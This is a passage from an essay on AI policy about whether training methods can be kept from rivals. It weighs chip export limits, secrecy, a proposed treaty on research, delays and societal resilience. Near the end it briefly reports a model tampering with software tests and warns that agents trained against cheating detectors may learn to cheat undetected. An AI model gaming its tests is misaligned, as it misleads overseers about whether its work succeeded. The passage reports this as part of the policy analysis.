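Microsoft used 8,000 advanced chips to pre-train MAI-Thinking-1. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s could perform the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1 in about five months. A model that needed ten times as much compute would take more than four years. The rule therefore allows enough compute in a single data centre for experiments and modest training runs, but not for a frontier model.

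A developer might try to rent a smaller amount of computing power in each of several places. The rule counts data centres together if they are linked and work as one, which covers most pre-training runs. Some other work, such as generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning, is easier to split between sites.

The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Constantin adds that this would delay Kimi K4 to around mid-2027. This is a worst-case forecast made a week after the rule took effect. The six-month figure must count some upgrades as major releases, since Moonshot released Kimi K2 and K3 a year apart, in July 2025 and July 2026.

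A longer interval between releases would still put Moonshot further behind the frontier on average. If a model is four months behind at release and remains the company's best for six months, it is on average 4 + 3 = 7 months behind over that time. With a 12-month interval, the average rises to 4 + 6 = 10 months. This assumes that Moonshot releases no upgrades in between and that each new model is still only four months behind when it appears.

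Constantin reports that Moonshot, looking for alternatives, has stepped up efforts to rent computers in Europe, where it would still face the worldwide limit, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. How far the rule slows Moonshot will depend on how many licences BIS grants, how well it enforces the limit and how good the Chinese chips are. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule took effect, so the rule cannot have caused the initial delay, but one source told Reuters that the rule could push the release into 2027.

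Chip limits affect a developer's ability to use a recipe, but they don't stop knowledge of it from spreading. Moonshot's engineers will know as much about training agents after February as before, and they can still publish their methods, which developers with plenty of chips can then use. Anyone can already download the weights of Kimi K3, and the limits don't change that. If Moonshot later gets enough chips, it can apply what it has learned in the meantime.

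### Which routes each measure leaves open

In the table, "narrowed" means a measure makes a route slower, riskier or more expensive without closing it. Of these measures, only trade-secret suits directly restrict what a company can gain by hiring a rival's staff, and xAI's suit against OpenAI failed.

| Measure | Papers and released code | Leaks and theft | Hired staff | Rival's outputs | Independent discovery |
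|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding or delaying papers | Narrowed | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Redacting outside assessments | Narrowed | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Hiding a model's reasoning | Open | Open | Open | Narrowed | Open |
| Country bans and identity checks | Open | Open | Open | Narrowed | Open |
| Keeping a model internal | Open | Open | Open | Closed for that model | Open |
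| Security for weights and data | Open | Narrowed, least for short descriptions | Open | Open | Open |
| Trade-secret suits | Open | Narrowed | Narrowed | Open | Open |
| Advisory on distillation | Open | Open | Open | Narrowed | Open |
| Limits on chips | Open, but harder to use | Open, but harder to use | Open, but harder to use | Open, but harder to use | Narrowed, because experiments need chips |

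## Arguments for and against trying to contain methods

People favour containment for different reasons. Some want American companies to keep their lead over Chinese ones. Some want every developer to stop improving the methods. Others only want a few more months to prepare for what new models can do. An objection to one of these aims may not apply to the others.

### Keeping secrets to preserve a lead

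Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a prominent case for secrecy in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought companies might build AI as capable as people within a few years, and argued that the methods for building it would become America's most important defence secrets.

His argument starts with the value of the methods. He estimated that compute efficiency normally improves about threefold a year. A rival that missed two years of these gains would need about 10 times the leader's compute to keep up, and one that missed four years would need 100 times. By comparison, he guessed that export controls on chips raise Chinese companies' compute costs threefold.

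A rival falls that far behind only if it discovers none of the methods itself. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead by default, and named reinforcement learning and synthetic data as likely sources of the next breakthrough. Three months later OpenAI made such a breakthrough with o1, but DeepSeek matched it in mathematics about four months after that. Leaked secrets cannot fully explain how quickly DeepSeek caught up, because it already had part of its own method.

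Aschenbrenner also claimed that companies guarded their methods badly. He said that thousands of people knew the most important ones, that companies did almost no background checks, and that researchers discussed their work at parties in San Francisco. He believed better security would work, since perhaps only dozens of people at a company need to know exactly how to implement a breakthrough. He noted that trading firms protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But AI companies, unlike trading firms, sell a product whose outputs competitors can train on.

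Tighter security would slow research. Aschenbrenner replied that America would do better to advance at 90% of full speed and keep its secrets than to advance at full speed and have everything stolen. Real security would be neither perfect nor useless, but his point survives a more realistic comparison. Suppose half of a leader's new methods currently reach rivals, so that it keeps 50% of its progress to itself. Security that slows research by 10% preserves that advantage if

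0.9 × (1 − share that still leaks) ≥ 0.5,

which requires the share to fall only from 50% to about 44%. Whether security can achieve even this depends on how many methods rivals would discover anyway.

The last premise is that a lead improves safety. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would mean a desperate race. But a longer lead helps only if the leader uses the time to work on safety, which secrecy doesn't ensure. American companies also compete with one another, so if one slowed down, another might overtake it.

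### Stopping the research itself

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, would restrict the leaders too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of runs above 10²².

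These limits would not last without restrictions on research. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² after

ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

Anyone could then train it without being monitored. A sudden advance would bring that date closer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An approach other than today's deep learning might need far less compute still.

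The draft treaty bans research that would significantly improve the training of general-purpose AI, along with funding, teaching or publishing it. It exempts work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. To check compliance, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

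Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and they admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could escape notice. American law offers a partial precedent. Since 1946 it has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produces it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional.

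Unlike secrecy, a ban on research also covers independent discovery, but it needs far more cooperation. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The team acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

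Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Some companies hope to shorten the work by having AI do the safety research. The team replies that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies the halt, but someone who thinks the chance is far smaller could accept every other premise and still reject the treaty.

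### How much time closing a route buys

Partial containment often disappoints because a rival needs only one open route to a method. Suppose there are four independent routes, such as papers, leaks, hired staff and the rival's own discovery, and each takes 12 months on average, with the same chance of success every month. The average wait is then about 12 months divided by the number of open routes, so closing one of the four lengthens it only from about three months to about four.

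| Routes still open | Average wait | Chance that the method is still secret after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 months | 14% |
| 3 | 4 months | 22% |
| 2 | 6 months | 37% |
| 1 | 12 months | 61% |

Closing one route gains a month, and closing three gains nine. The invented numbers matter less than the assumptions, and several of these could change the conclusion:

- **Equal speed.** If one route takes 4 months on average and the other three take 12, the average wait is 2 months. Closing the fast route doubles it to 4, while closing a slow one raises it only to 2.4. A government should therefore find out which route is fastest before it chooses a measure.
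- **Independence.** A rival that loses one route can put more effort into the rest, as Moonshot reportedly did when it turned to Google's and Meta's models. If closing one route leads the rival to speed up the other three from 12 months to 9, the average wait is 3 months again.
- **A constant rate.** A rival needs about three months for a new training run however it learned the method. Adding this to every row means that closing one route extends the total from 6 months to 7, a smaller proportional gain.
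- **A complete recipe by any route.** If a rival needs two parts of a recipe, and each can arrive by only one 12-month route, the average wait is 18 months. Closing either route then stops the rival completely. This favours guarding things that are hard to rebuild, such as large collections of training environments.

The table also covers only one rival. With five equally capable rivals working independently, the first would succeed after about 18 days on average.

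### What defenders can do with a delay

Even if a method were kept perfectly secret, a dangerous ability would not stay expensive forever. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper chips and better methods. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that every developer, including the leader, gets more performance for the same money.

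For example, suppose a model with a dangerous hacking skill costs $300 million to train today, and a small group has $1 million to spend. Assume that chips deliver twice as much computing per dollar every two years, and that better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year. The time until the small group can afford such a model depends on how much of the progress in methods reaches it:

- If all of it does, the cost falls to $1 million in about 4 years.
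- If half of it does, measured on a logarithmic scale, the cost takes about 6.4 years to fall that far.
- If none does and the group finds nothing itself, cheaper chips alone take about 16.5 years.

Containment could therefore matter a great deal if it worked well. In the 4-year case, a leader that spends $1 billion gets a model that would have cost $300 billion at the start. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover dangerous abilities first and could use their stronger models to build defences before others catch up. The leader's advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for software that reads handwritten digits. In some fields, such as biotechnology, even a better model may not stop an attack.

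In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that governments cannot keep a fixed level of ability away from criminals indefinitely, because a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. But she supports limited delays. She calls the time before an ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", which governments could use to help power companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. AISI similarly describes the gap of four to seven months in hacking skills as preparation time for defenders.

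How much a delay helps depends on how fast defenders work. If a country's hospitals replaced their vulnerable computer systems at a steady pace over two years, they would finish 21% of the work in five months and 33% in eight. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026), Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI notes that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. But delay can keep useful tools from defenders. The same article reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach.

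Toner does not claim that preparation will always be enough. Several new threats might arrive at once, or the necessary repairs might take too long. She also limits her argument to people misusing AI and is much less confident that society could adapt to systems that escape human control.

### When publication helps attackers

A developer can publish some of its work and withhold the rest. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge a disclosure by comparing how much it would help attackers and defenders.

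Publishing knowledge gives attackers little if they would have found it anyway, or if they lack the skill and resources to use it. Defenders also gain little when they already knew about the danger or have no affordable defence. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because programmers can fix it within weeks and distribute the fix automatically. AI that imitates voices is harder to defend against, because people cannot easily stop trusting familiar voices. Criminals have used it to pose as a company's chief executive on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication increases misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases.

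Publishing a method most helps people who can use it but could not discover it themselves. For agent training methods, these are probably companies that have plenty of chips but lack some of the know-how. A criminal gang could not afford the training run, and the leading laboratories may already know the method. Criminals could benefit later if one of those companies uses the method to train a model and then publishes its weights. Harness code is easier for less skilled attackers to use, but good harnesses are already public.

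Researchers often defend publication by saying that another team will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow, since otherwise every team can use the others as an excuse to publish.

Secrecy helps most when a rival has reached the wrong conclusion. Aschenbrenner cites Enrico Fermi's 1940 measurements of graphite, which suggested that it could be used in a nuclear reactor. Fermi's colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish them. German physicists tested impure graphite, got a misleading result, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. A published paper might have corrected their mistake. AI developers can usually recover from such a mistake sooner, because small experiments are cheap to repeat.

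### Scrutiny and the concentration of power

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out of their framework benefits of openness that are unrelated to misuse. For example, openness lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on and hold them to account. Protecting methods can weaken that accountability, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings did.

Secrecy can also hold back safety research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that laboratories can reduce risk more by combining complementary skills than by working separately, and that hostility between them makes a disaster more likely. A laboratory that keeps everything it knows about training secret will find it hard to collaborate.

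The measures would also give a few people more power. Aschenbrenner's plan to protect AI from foreign spies includes isolated data centres, security clearances, constant monitoring of staff and limits on their freedom to leave. He thinks this would require the government's help. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, objects that such controls tend to escalate. Because methods and models keep spreading, a government determined to stop the spread would need to license releases, restrict open-weight models and perhaps limit where researchers can travel.

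Kapoor and Narayanan cite encryption as a warning. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it. Court rulings and executive action later reversed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Scher and colleagues reply that doing nothing is worse, because the first developer to build superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a reasonable defence of their treaty, which would stop the leading developer as well as its rivals. It doesn't justify secrecy that lets the leader continue with fewer competitors, because that would bring such a concentration of power closer.

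### Resilience as the better investment

Critics of containment would rather spend the effort on resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

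Part of the case against containment is that AI is hard to control. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which few people can obtain. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no real equivalent, with compute the closest. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) says that controls become less practical as more companies learn to build advanced systems, and that they block beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could undo containment, and would do more damage in a society that had relied on containment.

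Kapoor and Narayanan cite computer security as evidence that resilience can work. Programs that search for software flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download. Both attackers and defenders could use them, but defenders often had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early internet went through a painful period in which teenagers could bring down major websites.

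Scher and colleagues think at least one AI-enabled technology will almost certainly be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against, and suggest biological weapons as a possible example. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical know-how, so governments can intervene at those points without controlling AI.

The positions are closer than they sound. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested too little in resilience. A country that expects only a few months of delay should begin preparing at once, and preparation helps however a method spreads. But resilience against human attackers does not fully answer Scher and colleagues, who mainly fear a system that nobody can control.

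### Whether safety methods can spread alone

Many methods make models both safer and more capable, which complicates the appealing compromise of sharing safety methods freely and holding back those that improve capabilities. DPO, for instance, trains a model towards whichever answer the developer prefers. The equation is the same whether that answer is a refusal to help build a weapon or a better bug fix.

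*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of safety research that also improves performance. MIRI's draft treaty covers advances in post-training, so its research body would have to decide whether a better way to align models was also a prohibited way to improve their performance.

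Safety and capability are even harder to separate in agents. When Microsoft stopped its model from tampering with software tests, it discouraged cheating and made the tests a more accurate guide to whether a repair worked. A developer that copied those safeguards would probably get an agent that was both more honest and more capable.

Instead of sharing algorithms, developers could share examples of harmful requests with preferred and rejected answers. But anyone could swap the two sets of answers and use the data to train a harmful model. Tools for detecting misuse can also help people evade detection. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a system that can both write and detect fake news. When researchers used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that passed were harder to catch.

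Some safety research is less risky to share. Bucknall and colleagues favour cooperation on shared safety protocols and on ways to verify how other countries are using AI. They are more wary of cooperation on tests of AI systems' biological or nuclear skills, which can reveal sensitive information, and on jointly written software, in which one side could hide a flaw. They point out that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how to build a better bomb.

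The closest equivalent for agents might be a test that detects dangerous behaviour, shared without the training method that corrects it. The test could still help developers train agents, because any automatic test can be used as a grader in reinforcement learning. If the test detects cheating, an agent trained with it may become more reliable, but it may also learn to cheat in ways the test misses.
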